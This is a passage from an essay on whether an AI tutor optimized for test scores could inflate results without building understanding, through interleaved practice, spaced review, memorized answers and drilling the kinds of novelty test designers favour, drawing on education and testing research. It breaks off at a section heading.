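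The strongest evidence that such training lasts is a preregistered trial by Rohrer, Dedrick and colleagues (2019, in print 2020), *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*. According to the funder's summary, the Institute of Education Sciences' *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, the trial involved 787 seventh-grade pupils in 54 classes at five Florida schools. The researchers randomly assigned each class to mostly interleaved or mostly blocked worksheets. All pupils got the same problems, and only the order differed. Over 103 days they completed eight worksheets with four kinds of problem: expressions, inequalities, graphs and circles. Ten days later both groups did the same mixed review worksheet, and 33 days after that they took an unannounced test.

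The interleaved classes scored 61% and the blocked classes 38%. The difference is 0.83 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.97), which is very large for a change that only shuffles worksheets. The comparison may understate the effect of choosing, since the blocked classes had practised it once on the review. The What Works Clearinghouse gave the trial's design its highest rating in a 2020 review. However, the researchers wrote the test themselves, and all the schools were in one district.

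A larger replication has so far found a much smaller effect. Matlen, in *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2026), reports preliminary results for 813 pupils in 51 classes across eight school districts, who practised online for a full school year. Four weeks after the last worksheet, the interleaved classes were ahead by 0.18 standard deviations, a little over a fifth of the earlier effect and on the edge of statistical significance (p = .05). The setting, the platform and the length of the programme all changed, so it is hard to say why the effect was smaller. The Florida result is probably an optimistic estimate of what an online tutor would achieve.

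Practice in choosing a method still helps after a month partly because the practice is spaced. Mixed worksheets spread each kind of problem over many weeks, and people remember better what they have practised at intervals. Spacing doesn't explain the whole benefit, though. Taylor and Rohrer spaced the practice equally in both groups and still found a large benefit from mixing.

The other part is the cue for choosing a procedure. As Rohrer and colleagues point out, a pupil who does twelve slope problems in a row can solve them all without noticing the word "slope". She has linked the procedure to that day's lesson, which won't be there to cue her on a test a month later. A pupil with mixed worksheets has had to link each procedure to something in the problem itself, which will still be there on the test. With four kinds of problem, she has only four such links to remember, and she rehearses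 them repeatedly.

### Problems outside the practised set

All of this concerns new examples of problem types the pupils had practised. The replication used 12 test questions that were isomorphic to those in the review worksheets, meaning they had the same structure but different surface features. The Florida trial also used isomorphic problems, according to *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics* (Samani and Pan, 2021). The pupils therefore showed that they could choose among four procedures when one was always right, but they never had to recognize that none of them fitted.

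The trial tested pupils on only four kinds of problem, so its result, 61% against 38%, doesn't show how much they improved on any other kind. Suppose those four make up a tenth of the target domain. If mixed practice helped only with them, the 23-point gain on the test would be a gain of 2.3 points across the domain, and the other 20.7 would be inflation. If it helped equally with every kind of problem, there would be no inflation.

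Samani and Pan tested something closer to the second possibility with 350 students in two lecture groups of a university physics course. For four weeks, one group had interleaved homework and the other had blocked homework, with the same 84 problems, and then the groups swapped. Each half of the experiment ended with a surprise test of three problems, all harder than the homework. Two required students to combine topics in a way that no homework problem had, and the other put a single topic into a new scenario. The students had last practised the topics more than a week earlier.

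Interleaving raised the average score from 43% to 54% on one test and from 27% to 47% on the other. Because the groups had swapped, a stronger lecture group can't explain both results. This is evidence that mixed practice can help beyond the exact structures practised. It also fits what we would expect from templates, since the students still had to recognize familiar topics and recall their formulas, and the markers gave credit for that. Interleaving improved formula recall by 0.41 and 0.96 standard deviations on the two tests. It improved completely correct answers, which required students to put the pieces together without an error, by 0.25 and 0.40. Even with interleaving, no more than about a third of the answers were completely right.

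On the homework, the same students did worse with mixed problems, getting 69% and 67% right in the two halves of the course, compared with 74% and 76% for blocked ones. They also believed they were learning less. A developer who selected a tutor by practice scores or student ratings would probably have discarded interleaving. One who selected by delayed test scores would tend to keep it, and to fill the mixed worksheets with the kinds of problem on the test.

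## Can memorised answers survive the delay and pass as transfer?

Drilled templates help with problems that call for a procedure. Many exam questions call for an explanation or a conclusion instead, and students can learn those by heart. Take a biology student who has memorized this sentence:

*Water moves by osmosis through a partially permeable membrane, from the more dilute solution to the more concentrated one.*

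Suppose a student has to explain in an exam why a slug shrivels under salt. The marking scheme gives one mark each for naming osmosis, mentioning the membrane and stating which way the water moves. She has never seen this problem, but her memorised sentence gets all three marks. It would also get them for explaining why raisins swell in water or why a slice of potato goes limp in brine, even if she has no idea why water behaves this way.

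An optimizing tutor can use past papers and earlier students' scores to work out which sentences are worth learning. Those sentences can then raise a student's score if the student still remembers them on the day of the test and they fit the questions.

### Forgetting and half-lives

A simple model of forgetting uses the idea of a half-life:

**recall = 2^(−t/h)**

Here t is the time since the student last reviewed an answer, and h is the half-life, the time it takes for her chance of recalling the answer to halve.

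Suppose the teaching ends 30 days before the test. If an answer has a half-life of 10 days, the chance of recalling it halves three times, from 100% to 12.5%. With a half-life of 60 days, the chance is still about 71%. A student who had memorized 100 sentences would remember 12 or 13 of them in the first case and about 71 in the second.

So after the delay, a student has forgotten most of what she crammed but still remembers most of what she memorized well. The formula gives the same result whether or not she understands the sentences.

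Reviews at suitable intervals lengthen the half-life. If each review multiplied it by 2.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, two reviews would raise it from 10 days to 62.5. The test's designers could then wait 120 days instead of 30, which would cut recall to 26%. A third review would raise recall to 59%.

A tutor that stays in touch with its students during the delay doesn't need their memory of the answers to have a long half-life. If it reviewed the answers with them three days before the test, they would recall 81% of them with a half-life of only 10 days.

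Forgetting slows over time, so a fixed half-life tends to underestimate how much people remember after a long delay. The best evidence on timing comes from an experiment that measured recall up to a year later.

### Timing reviews for a known test date

Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts over the internet, such as that Norway eats more spicy Mexican food than any other European nation. Everyone practised until they had answered each question correctly once. After a gap of three minutes to 105 days, they went through all the questions twice more and saw the right answers. The final test came 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after that review.

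For each delay, recall rose and then fell as the gap grew. The researchers tried six or seven gaps per delay and also estimated the best gap from a curve fitted to the results.

| Days from review to test | Best gap tried (days) | Estimated best gap (days) | Gain in recall over the three-minute gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| 35 | 11 | 8 | 59% |
| 70 | 21 | 12 | 111% |
| 350 | 21 | 27 | 77% |

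A tutor whose last session is 35 days before the test should first teach each answer about eight days before that session, then review it in that session. If the test comes almost a year after the last session, the tutor should first teach each answer about four weeks before that session.

With a delay of 70 days, the best gap more than doubled recall for the same amount of review. The difference was clear in groups of about 50 people, so a developer testing different review schedules would not need many students to discover that spacing improves recall.

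Nobody can work out from general principles that Norwegians like spicy Mexican food. The participants had to remember it, and well-timed review still helped them do so 350 days later. A longer delay makes the tutor's job harder, but a test that students can pass from memory still doesn't measure understanding.

Software has timed reviews this way for years. In the school course that Lindsey and colleagues (2014) studied, students who could choose which chapter to practise concentrated on the one their next quiz would cover. One of the experiment's schedulers instead picked an earlier chapter for review, after a gap that research suggested would suit most students.

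In 2016 Burr Settles and Brendan Meeder of Duolingo, a language-learning company, published half-life regression, which estimates the half-life of each learner's memory of each word. It calculates the half-life as h = 2^(θ·x), where x describes the learner's history with the word, including how often they have got it right and wrong, and θ is a set of weights fitted to many learners' records. Since 2023 Anki, a popular flashcard program, has offered a scheduler that fits a forgetting curve to the user's own reviews.

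A tutor can also learn when to schedule reviews without anyone giving it a formula. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward, which here could be the number of answers a student recalls on the test date. Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan trained a scheduler this way in 2017, and it did about as well as common hand-written rules. However, their students were simulated and forgot according to formulas the researchers had chosen.

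Some AI tutors already combine explanations with scheduled review. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (Feng, Tian and Zhao, 2026) describes AITutor, which helps Chinese pupils prepare for the Zhongkao, the entrance exam for senior high school. Pupils can save a problem to a "wrong-book", and the program brings it back for spaced review. This can strengthen a pupil's memory of the answer as well as her grasp of the method, because the problem that returns is the one she saved.

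### What practice at recalling answers earns on new questions

Reviews of this kind usually rely on retrieval practice, in which students recall an answer from memory instead of rereading it. Pan and Rickard (2018), in *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, combined 192 results from 122 experiments, with 10,382 participants, on how well the benefit carries over to questions the students had not practised. On average, students who had practised recall scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on the new questions (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.50) than students who had reread or otherwise restudied the material.

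The average covers very different kinds of change. These are five of the six categories that Pan and Rickard distinguished (the sixth concerns word associations):

| What changed between practice and test | Advantage of recall practice (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question's format, such as multiple choice to short answer | 0.58 | 0.43 to 0.73 |
| The question now required an application or an inference | 0.32 | 0.09 to 0.56 |
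| The student had to solve a new problem | 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.65 |
| The question asked for a different part of the same fact | 0.22 | −0.02 to 0.45 |
| The question was about material studied but not practised | 0.16 | −0.10 to 0.43 |

The last row matters most for score inflation, because practising some of the answers had no reliable benefit for the rest of the material.

Practice at recalling one part of a fact may not help students recall even another part of the same fact. In one experiment that Pan and Rickard describe, students practised recalling who sold Louisiana to Thomas Jefferson. This did not help them when a later question named the seller and asked what Jefferson had bought. A tutor can avoid this problem by drilling the fact in both directions.

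The benefit was 0.58 standard deviations when the new question had the same answer as a practised one, and 0.28 when it didn't. Pan and Rickard give an example of a new question with a practised answer. A student first learns that the word for the consistency of a measurement is "reliability". Later she reads about Jon, who weighs a stone three times on the same scale and gets three different readings, and she has to say what the scale lacks. She has to apply the concept to a new case, but she has already practised the answer.

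The other condition that favoured transfer was what Pan and Rickard call elaborated retrieval practice, such as having students explain an answer in their own words or giving them feedback that explains why it is right. The estimated advantage was 0.21 with neither elaboration nor a matching answer, and 0.78 with both.

The lower figure is probably too high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. After Pan and Rickard corrected for this, the advantage without matching answers or elaboration was close to zero. Matching answers added 0.36 and elaboration added 0.18. The experiments being compared also differed in other ways, so these figures don't prove that matching answers caused the difference. But they suggest that a tutor could gain more on new questions by drilling the answers those questions require than by adding explanations to its drills.

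Andrew Butler's 2010 experiments are among the best-known demonstrations of transfer. Students read passages and then either reread them or took repeated tests on them. In one practice question, the tested students had to say how a bat's wings differ from a bird's. A week later, both groups had to say how an aircraft modelled on bat wings would differ from a traditional one. The tested students did better on new questions of this kind than those who had reread the passages.

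Under Barnett and Ceci's scheme, moving from animals to aircraft is far transfer because the field of knowledge changes. But a student who remembers that bat wings are more flexible already has most of the answer. She still has to see that the fact applies, but that takes much less thought than working out how an unfamiliar wing would behave.

### Conclusions that students have to put together

A stored answer is less useful when the student has to combine several facts. Randy Tran, Doug Rohrer and Harold Pashler tested this in four experiments published in 2015. Participants studied sets of related statements and then either reread them or practised filling in missing words. Filling in the words improved their memory of the statements, but not their answers to questions about what could be deduced from them.

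Eglington and Kang (2018), in *Retrieval Practice Benefits Deductive Inference*, repeated one of the experiments and got the same result, with 42% correct on the inference questions after recall practice and 41% after rereading. They suspected that showing the statements one at a time was the problem. In further experiments, participants studied sets of seven to nine sentences and took a test two days later. Recall practice improved inference more than rereading did when all the sentences in a set were on screen together, but not when they appeared one at a time. Students apparently need a chance to connect the facts while they are learning them.

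Recall practice can even hinder transfer. *Transitive inference and the testing effect* (2023) reports that practice at recalling individual comparisons, such as "Ann is older than Ben" and "Ben is older than Cara", made people worse at drawing conclusions from them, such as "Ann is older than Cara".

Memorization could still work despite these results, because students in all of these studies practised the premises, and an optimizing tutor could have them practise the conclusions too. Ordering eight people by age gives seven comparisons between neighbours (the premises) and 21 others that follow from them (the conclusions). A tutor could drill all 28. With 100 people, there are 99 premises and 4,851 conclusions, which is too many to drill. So a test's protection against memorization depends on how many conclusions it could include.

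### Practising higher-order questions

Agarwal (2019) asked in *Retrieval practice & Bloom's taxonomy* whether fact quizzes improve more demanding kinds of thinking. Bloom's taxonomy ranks mental tasks, with remembering at the bottom and others, such as analysing and evaluating, further up. Agarwal compared fact quizzes with quizzes of "higher-order" questions from the upper levels.

Matuschak's notes, *Agarwal, P. (2019). Retrieval Practice & Bloom's Taxonomy*, describe the design of the experiments. In the first experiment, 48 undergraduates learned some material by studying it once, some by studying it twice, some with a fact quiz and some with a higher-order quiz. Two days later they took both fact and higher-order tests. Quizzes raised scores by about ten percentage points, but only when the quiz and the test were the same type. On the higher-order test, students did no better after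 fact quizzes than after studying the material again.

This experiment can't show whether teaching students to reason improved their analysis or whether they remembered their quiz answers. The final test rephrased the quiz questions and reordered the multiple-choice options, so students who had chosen a conclusion on the quiz could recognize it two days later without repeating the reasoning.

### Does reasoning need remembered facts?

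A defender of memorization could object that all this treats memory and understanding as alternatives. The psychologist Daniel Willingham, quoted on a College of Charleston teaching blog, says that "thinking well requires knowing facts." A student who has never heard of osmosis is unlikely to explain the slug, however well she reasons. Scheduled review might therefore raise transfer scores by giving her facts to reason with.

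Several results support this. Smith and Karpicke (2014) had 372 people read educational texts and practise with short-answer questions, multiple-choice questions or a combination. A week later, all three kinds of practice had improved answers both to questions that repeated the text and to questions that required inferences. Eglington and Kang's participants also reasoned better after recall practice, provided they had seen the sentences together. Across the experiments Pan and Rickard reviewed, the benefit on new questions was larger where students had recalled more during practice.

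Agarwal's fact quizzes are the main evidence on the other side, and Learning and the Brain's *Factual Knowledge Must (Not?) Precede Higher Order Thinking* presents them as a challenge to Willingham. The challenge is weaker than it seems because all of Agarwal's undergraduates had studied the material. She compared students who had practised the facts with students who had read them, so nobody had to reason without any facts. Matuschak reports that in a later experiment with sixth-graders in a history class, quizzes that mixed facts with higher-order questions produced the best higher-order scores.

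Willingham's claim therefore stands, but a student who remembers the facts may still be unable to reason with them. In Tran, Rohrer and Pashler's experiments, participants remembered more but didn't draw better inferences.

### Tests that let memorized answers through

Short answers are the easiest to memorize, because the student doesn't have to show her reasoning. She gets the mark for writing "reliability" whether she has thought about Jon's scale or has learned to write that word whenever repeated measurements disagree.

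A small pool of likely conclusions makes this worse. Suppose every answer on an economics test is one of 20 conclusions, and the topic of a question narrows the choice to four. A student who has memorized all 20 and guesses among those four will be right a quarter of the time without following any argument. If the tutor has also taught her a telltale word for each conclusion, she could do much better.

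Asking for an explanation helps only if the marker can tell a worked-out explanation from a recited one. A marking scheme that awards points for set phrases rewards both equally, though it helps different markers give the same answer the same mark. An experienced science teacher told Feng and colleagues that a subject's conventions for notation, the order of tables and written explanations can affect a pupil's score, so AITutor keeps its solutions to methods and formats that the exam accepts. This helps pupils who understand a problem get credit for it, but it can also give the right wording to pupils who don't. One teacher's comment can't establish how many marks depend on these conventions.

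The memorized osmosis sentence fails when a question needs a different explanation. Suppose a cell sits in a strong solution of a substance that can pass through its membrane. A student relying on the sentence would predict that the cell loses water and shrinks. It does at first, but then the substance enters, water follows it, and the cell swells again. A student who knows why water moves might work this out, but one who knows only the sentence will get it wrong unless her tutor anticipated this case and had her memorize a second sentence.

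## Can a tutor predict which kinds of novelty test designers will choose?

Test designers can use only some of the twists that would defeat a memorized answer or a drilled template. No tutor can anticipate every such twist, but one that learns which ones designers favour can prepare students for those.

Far-transfer questions have to be solvable, fair and possible to mark, and each requirement limits what test designers can choose. A percentage question about batting averages favours pupils who follow cricket, and markers would struggle to agree on the answers to an open-ended task. Exam conditions limit the choice further, since everyone works alone, at a desk, on paper.

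Sensible advice to test writers can narrow their choices further. *Assessment choices*, the American Society for Cell Biology's guide for instructors, lists the dimensions of transfer that Barnett and Ceci described and suggests that instructors use them to decide what to measure and to control what they don't want to vary. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it also makes next year's test easier to predict if the instructor varies the same dimensions again.

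### One problem, seven changes

A novelty type is one kind of change that makes a test problem differ from practised ones. Suppose pupils have practised problems like this:

*A coat costs £40, and the shop takes 25% off. What does it cost now?*

The answer is £30. The table shows seven ways to alter the problem, and what a tutor could drill to prepare pupils for each.

| Novelty type | Altered problem | Answer | Possible drill |
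| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New setting | A pond has 40 frogs, and 25% of them die in a drought. How many are left? | 30 | Look for a whole and a percentage, whatever the story |
| Irrelevant information | A shop has 12 coats at £40 each and takes 25% off the price. What does one coat cost now? | £30 | Cross out numbers that the question doesn't need |
| New format | A price list shows the coat at £40, and a poster says "25% off everything". What does the coat cost? | £30 | Copy the numbers from lists and charts into one sentence |
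| Different unknown | After a 25% reduction, a coat costs £30. What did it cost before? | £40 | If the old price is missing, divide by 0.75 |
| Extra step | A shop takes 25% off a £40 coat, then another 10% off the new price. What does it cost now? | £27 | Work out one change at a time |
| Claim to judge | A shop cuts the price of a £40 coat by 25%, then raises the new price by 25%. The owner says it costs £40 again. Is he right? | No, it costs £37.50 | Work out the number and compare it with the claim |
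| Missing information | A shop takes £10 off a coat. What percentage is that? | Impossible to tell | If a number you need is missing, write "not enough information" |

Most of these drills teach habits that a good mathematics teacher would recommend. But a pupil can follow them without understanding percentages. She can learn to divide £30 by 0.75 when the old price is missing, and still not know why adding 25% to £30 would be wrong.

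A designer could also ask pupils to invent a percentage problem, or to persuade the shop owner that he has made a mistake, but markers would find it harder to agree on how to score the answers.

Each far-transfer question has a novelty type as well as a topic, so a test can cover every topic evenly while using very few novelty types. Suppose real problems differ from practised ones in 20 equally important ways, and the test uses only five of them, equally often. A pupil initially solves 30% of problems of each type. Drilling one type raises her success rate on it to 70% and does nothing for the others. If her tutor drills the five types on the test, her expected score rises from 30% to 70%, but her success rate across all 20 types rises only from 30% to 40%, so 30 of the 40 points she gains on the test are inflation. Spreading the questions over more topics, the natural remedy for reallocation,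 would not reduce this inflation.

Designers can also combine changes. Seven novelty types give 21 pairs, but many pairs add little protection because pupils can apply the drills in turn. If a shop has 12 coats at £40 each and takes off 25% and then 10%, a drilled pupil crosses out the 12, applies one discount at a time and gets £27. In other pairs, the changes interfere with each other. For example, *A shop has 12 coats and takes £10 off each. What percentage is that?* includes an irrelevant number and leaves out a necessary one, the original price. A pupil who expects two numbers finds two, and may divide 10 by 12.

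### Teaching pupils to expect altered problems

Teachers can deliberately prepare pupils for specific kinds of novelty, and some researchers have tested the effects. They wanted to help pupils, not to inflate scores. Primary-school children often fail to apply a method they know when a word problem looks unfamiliar, so the researchers taught them how familiar and unfamiliar problems are connected.

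In *Explicitly Teaching for Transfer*, Fuchs, Fuchs and colleagues (2002) worked with 40 fourth-graders with mathematics disabilities. Tutors taught small groups the rules for solving certain kinds of problem. They also taught pupils to group problems that need the same method into broader categories, and prompted them to look for those categories in new problems. With the coat problem, for instance, a pupil might replace the category "sale prices" with "part of an amount is taken away", then look for that in a problem about frogs.

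Some pupils had this tutoring, some practised real-world problems on a computer, some had both, and a control group had neither. The tutored pupils improved reliably more than the control group on story problems and on transfer story problems. On real-world problems, the effects were moderate to large but not statistically significant.

That last result does not show a failure to transfer, because with about ten pupils per group, a simple comparison of two groups would need a difference of nearly a full standard deviation to reach significance. The computer practice had pupils work directly on real-world problems, yet it added little to the tutoring.

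*Explicitly teaching for transfer* (2003) reports a later, larger trial by the same group, with 24 third-grade teachers, 375 pupils and treatments lasting 16 weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the teachers to conditions. Some classes learned only solution methods. Others also had the lessons on transfer, with broader categories and prompts to search for them. The remaining teachers taught lessons of their own design.

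The researchers measured transfer at three increasing distances from the lessons: immediate, near and far. Teaching solution methods helped on the immediate- and near-transfer measures. Teaching for transfer added a further benefit on the near- and far-transfer measures.

A tutor aiming at far-transfer scores would look for this pattern. A developer who judged lessons by the far-transfer measure would have kept the time spent on transfer, which the immediate measure alone gave little reason to include. Random assignment makes it unlikely that better pupils explain the difference. However, pupils in a class share a teacher, so the trial has at most 24 independent units, not 375.

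The meaning of the far-transfer gain depends on how closely the test's changes matched those in the lessons. If the lessons had taught pupils to find numbers in a chart and the test also put numbers in a chart, that question would be far transfer for the control classes but near transfer for the pupils who had those lessons. Both groups' answers would still count toward the same "far-transfer" score.

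Later tutoring programmes made the list of changes explicit. In one that IES, the Institute of Education Sciences, describes, tutors began with two weeks on foundations such as number lines, two-digit sums and checking that an answer makes sense. They then spent a week on each of three problem types, teaching pupils to understand the structure, recognize the type, solve it and apply the method to new problems. They also explicitly taught problems with the missing number in each position. In an addition problem, for example, that could be

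- 8 + 6 = ?
- 8 + ? = 14
- ? + 6 = 14

Similar tutoring for third-graders who struggled with mathematics and reading also covered irrelevant information, two-digit numbers, and relevant information placed in charts, graphs or pictures. Three of the seven novelty types in the coat table were among the changes taught: irrelevant information, a new format and a different unknown. Tutors who know word problems well can evidently predict many of the changes that a test writer is likely to make. An optimizing tutor could arrive at a similar list by trial and error, because lessons on changes that appear in the test would raise scores more than lessons on other changes.

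### Have the pupils learned to see structure?

The researchers' explanation is that pupils learned to group problems by how to solve them and stopped relying on how they look. Lessons that show pupils the same structure in many different-looking problems directly address the reliance on surface features that Chi and VanLehn describe.

Even a lesson on one type of novelty can require some grasp of structure. To cross out the 12 in the coat problem, a pupil has to see that the price of one coat doesn't depend on how many the shop has. A tutor can't replace this understanding with a rule about position, such as "ignore the first number", unless the test writer always puts the irrelevant number first.

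The other reading is that pupils learned specific ways a problem can be disguised, such as adding an extra number or hiding a number in a chart, so those changes no longer surprised them. Part of what makes a far-transfer problem hard is working out what has changed and whether it matters, and pupils had already learned some of this in their lessons.

A pupil may learn both to see a problem's structure and to recognise particular disguises, but the two kinds of learning should have different effects when a test includes changes that nobody taught. Suppose a tutor has covered irrelevant information, charts and missing quantities, and the test then asks pupils to judge a false claim about prices. Pupils who have learned to see structure should still have an advantage, though perhaps a smaller one, while those who have learned only the three disguises should do no better than untutored pupils.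 The 2002 trial's result on real-world problems probably comes closest to this comparison so far, but its 40 pupils were too few to settle the question.

### Reasoning tests and the rules behind them

Intelligence tests are a clearer case, because their designers want problems that nobody has practised and often build them from a known list of rules. In Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, each problem is a three-by-three grid with abstract figures in all but one cell. The person has to work out the rules behind the pattern and find the missing figure. According to *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices*, many experts consider the test the best single measure of general intelligence.

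Matrix problems can look very different while using the same rules. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* describes MatrixDeveloper, a program that generates these problems from six rules. The test creator chooses which rules a problem uses, and the program randomly varies the colour, shape and number of the symbols. It can produce a huge number of different pictures, but the six rules can be combined in only 63 ways. A student who knows all six rules only has to work out which of them a new problem uses.

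Krautter, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *Test Preparation in Figural Matrices Tests*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They used their own matrix test instead of Raven's, with 26 problems built from four rules. The two easy rules were addition, where the third cell in a row combines the symbols from the first two, and subtraction, where it shows what remains when one set is subtracted from the other. The two harder rules were intersection, where the third cell keeps only the symbols that appear in both of the first two, and single-element addition, where it keeps only those that appear in one but not the other.

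The 287 participants, mostly well educated, took the test online. Before it began, Krautter and colleagues showed randomly chosen groups either no rules, the easy ones, the difficult ones or all four. People built each answer from 20 symbols instead of picking a finished figure, which let the researchers score every rule separately. These are the median percentages of rules that each group applied correctly:

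| Rules taught | Participants | Easy rules | Difficult rules | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74 | 89 | 84 | 88 |
| Easy | 68 | 92 | 87 | 88 |
| Difficult | 78 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| All four | 67 | 95 | 92 | 92 |

Teaching only the difficult rules worked best. That group beat the group that learned all four rules, and it outscored the untaught group even on the easy rules, which it had not studied. Krautter and colleagues suggest that people who learn four rules pay less attention to the two that matter most. Learning the easy rules produced no detectable benefit on either kind of rule, so general familiarity with how the test works probably doesn't explain the gain.

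A short introduction raised the median score by seven points, even though the group was already close to the maximum. Weaker participants might have gained more, and might have benefited from the easy rules too. The result also shows why choosing lessons by test scores can work better than following an expert's plan. Krautter and colleagues had expected teaching all four rules to work best, but a tutor that tried each option on enough students would have found that teaching half of the lesson worked better than teaching all of it.

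They did not test whether the participants had become better at reasoning in general, which a few minutes of reading would probably not have done. *How to Get Better*, a study of short video lessons, reports that videos explaining the rules have raised scores on both matrix problems and number series. It treats such gains as usually specific to the test, and warns that universities or employers could overestimate applicants who have prepared this way.

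People can also pick up part of this knowledge without being taught. Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg (2015), in *Do We Really Become Smarter When Our Fluid-Intelligence Test Scores Improve?*, recorded the eye movements of 35 people as they solved Raven's problems in two sessions. People typically score higher the second time. Hayes and colleagues attributed a third of the variance in these gains to changes in strategy, which they identified from changes in where people looked and in what order.

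The one-third figure measures how well changes in eye movements predicted which people improved more, not how much of each person's gain came from strategy. When Hayes and colleagues removed the part that strategy explained, the remaining gains were no longer statistically significant, but a study of 35 people could easily have missed a modest real improvement. Causation could also run the other way, since better reasoning may lead people to look at the problem in a more orderly way. Still, a higher score on a test of novel problems isn't enough to show that someone has become better at dealing with novelty. Estrada (2015) makes the related point that to tell whether an ability itself has changed, researchers need several different measures of it.

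This kind of preparation probably helps more on some reasoning tests than on others. Armstrong and Woodley (2014) argue that people can improve most on tests that depend on rules, and that scores on Raven's matrices are particularly sensitive to retesting. They use the same idea to explain part of the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores across generations.

A mathematics or biology exam has no official list of six rules, and its novelty types are less regular than those of a matrix test. Pupils also need subject knowledge, which a list of novelty types doesn't supply. Learning the novelty types should therefore have a smaller effect on these exams, unless the questions come from a source as regular as MatrixDeveloper.

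### Are tests written by language models more predictable?

Teachers and exam boards can now have a language model write questions in seconds. If models vary their questions less than people do, tests will become easier to prepare for.

Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, compared 1,477 problems from an American mathematics curriculum with problems written by six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The problems covered 20 units, from sixth grade to high-school algebra. They measured variety by how much the wording overlapped, how similar the meanings were and which of nine types of task the pupil had to do. These types included computing a value, constructing a graph, connecting two representations and finding the error in someone's reasoning.

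The models' problems were more alike than the human-written ones on every measure. Computing a value made up about 49% of the human-written problems and 81% of the models' problems. Computing a value and constructing something together made up about 96% of the models' problems, while finding errors and connecting representations each made up less than 1%. A tutor that prepared students only for computing and constructing would therefore have left them unprepared for about 4% of the models' problems.

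Tan and colleagues then tried to get more variety, for example by asking a model for 20 different problems at once. The share of computing tasks fell to 64%, but error-finding and connecting tasks stayed about as rare as before. Much of the new variety was in numbers and vocabulary. After further training on human-written problems, two smaller models still produced computing and constructing tasks 96% of the time. A test writer who tells a model to be more original may therefore get new surface features on the same few task types.

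The comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. The curriculum's problems were written for many separate lessons, while the models worked from one summary of the whole unit each time. These were also practice problems, and someone writing a far-transfer test would ask for something less routine. Another AI model labeled the problems by task type, and human checkers agreed with 88% of its labels in a sample.

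*Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments* (2025) found no such narrowing when GPT-4o was asked to write reading-test questions that require different types of inference. The model often failed to produce the requested type, but its overall mix of types closely resembled the mix in the researchers' existing bank of human-written questions. GPT-4o may have done better than the mathematics models because it was given a set of named types to work through. But a tutor could learn the same mix from the human-written questions, so an AI-written test that matches it is no harder to predict than a human-written one.

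The quality of AI-written questions is a separate matter from predictability, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest field tests, with nearly 1,700 students in 91 American college classes. In 71 classes, students took ten multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote from their own course materials. In the other 20, all statistics classes, students took questions from a standard Advanced Placement exam written by human experts. Students got about 60% of the AI's questions right and 39% of the experts'. The AI's questions separated stronger students from weaker ones about as well as the experts' did.

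The classes were not randomly assigned, and the expert questions covered only statistics. Even if the result held everywhere, it would be weak evidence about predictability, because none of these students had a tutor that was tuned to the exam. A question that separates strong students from weak ones today may stop doing so once a tutor has drilled students on its type.

Isley and colleagues published the instructions they gave the model for writing unfamiliar questions. They told it to combine two or more concepts, require several steps, include wrong options that match common misconceptions, and use some non-routine scenarios. For those scenarios, they suggested putting a standard problem in a new context or adding a layer of complexity. Such a tutor, or anyone else preparing students for the exam, could use the same list of novelty types.

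Their system also had an AI judge that accepted or rejected each question. It checked that new questions differed from earlier ones, which should increase variety, but AI judges may also favour certain kinds of question. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), a Gemini model gave average ratings out of 5 of 4.80 to questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, 4.82 to GPT's questions and 4.89 to Gemini's. The differences are small, but the paper suggests that AI-written questions may simply match the phrasing and format that the judging models rate highly. If so, a system that keeps only the highest-rated questions would favour the most typical ones.

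Human experts may not notice the problem either. In *Looks good on paper*, 109 university lecturers chose questions for a mock exam, and 45% of their choices were AI-written. Yet the study concludes that the AI's exams worked less well as measurements than human ones. A lecturer who reads one question at a time can judge whether it is clear and correct, but will miss repetition that shows only across the whole set. IEA (2025), which runs the international school test TIMSS, had to remove duplicates from a set of AI-written mathematics and science questions.

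A question can be easy for a tutor to predict and still be hard for students. In the course described in *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), students averaged 74% on questions written with ChatGPT's help and 83% on the instructor's own. The ChatGPT-assisted questions were closer to the textbook, with an average similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.14 for the instructor's. An untutored student may have found them harder, but a tutor with the textbook would have been better able to predict them than the instructor's questions.

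An AI tutor has another advantage when a language model writes the test. *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks* (2025) cites evidence that language models repeat themselves and also produce text similar to that of other models. A tutor built on one model could therefore generate a few hundred practice questions that would probably resemble those another company's model would write for the exam. It could do this without past exams or earlier students' scores. Similar text doesn't guarantee correct predictions, however, and only a comparison with real exams would show how many questions the tutor would anticipate.

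## When does preparing for the test amount to understanding?

Suppose a tutor succeeds by all four routes: it picks the right topics, drills the right templates, times reviews of likely answers well and rehearses the twists that test designers favour. Its students can then handle every type of problem and every kind of novelty that a good test contains, and it is unclear what more anyone could want from them.

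Three points strengthen this defence of the tutor. Teachers can't observe understanding directly, so they have always judged it by what pupils can do. Most of the drills for the coat problem taught habits that a good teacher would recommend anyway. And in some subjects, the drill covers everything there is to learn. For example, a pupil who has memorized all 500 words on the vocabulary list knows the list, however she learned it.

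The definition of score inflation also supports the defence, but only for a test that matches the target domain. Real tests cover only part of the domain, so the defence works only if "every kind of novelty that a good test contains" means nearly every kind in the domain.

Even then, a critic could cite a well-known argument that a student might give all the right answers and still understand nothing.

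### Block's machine

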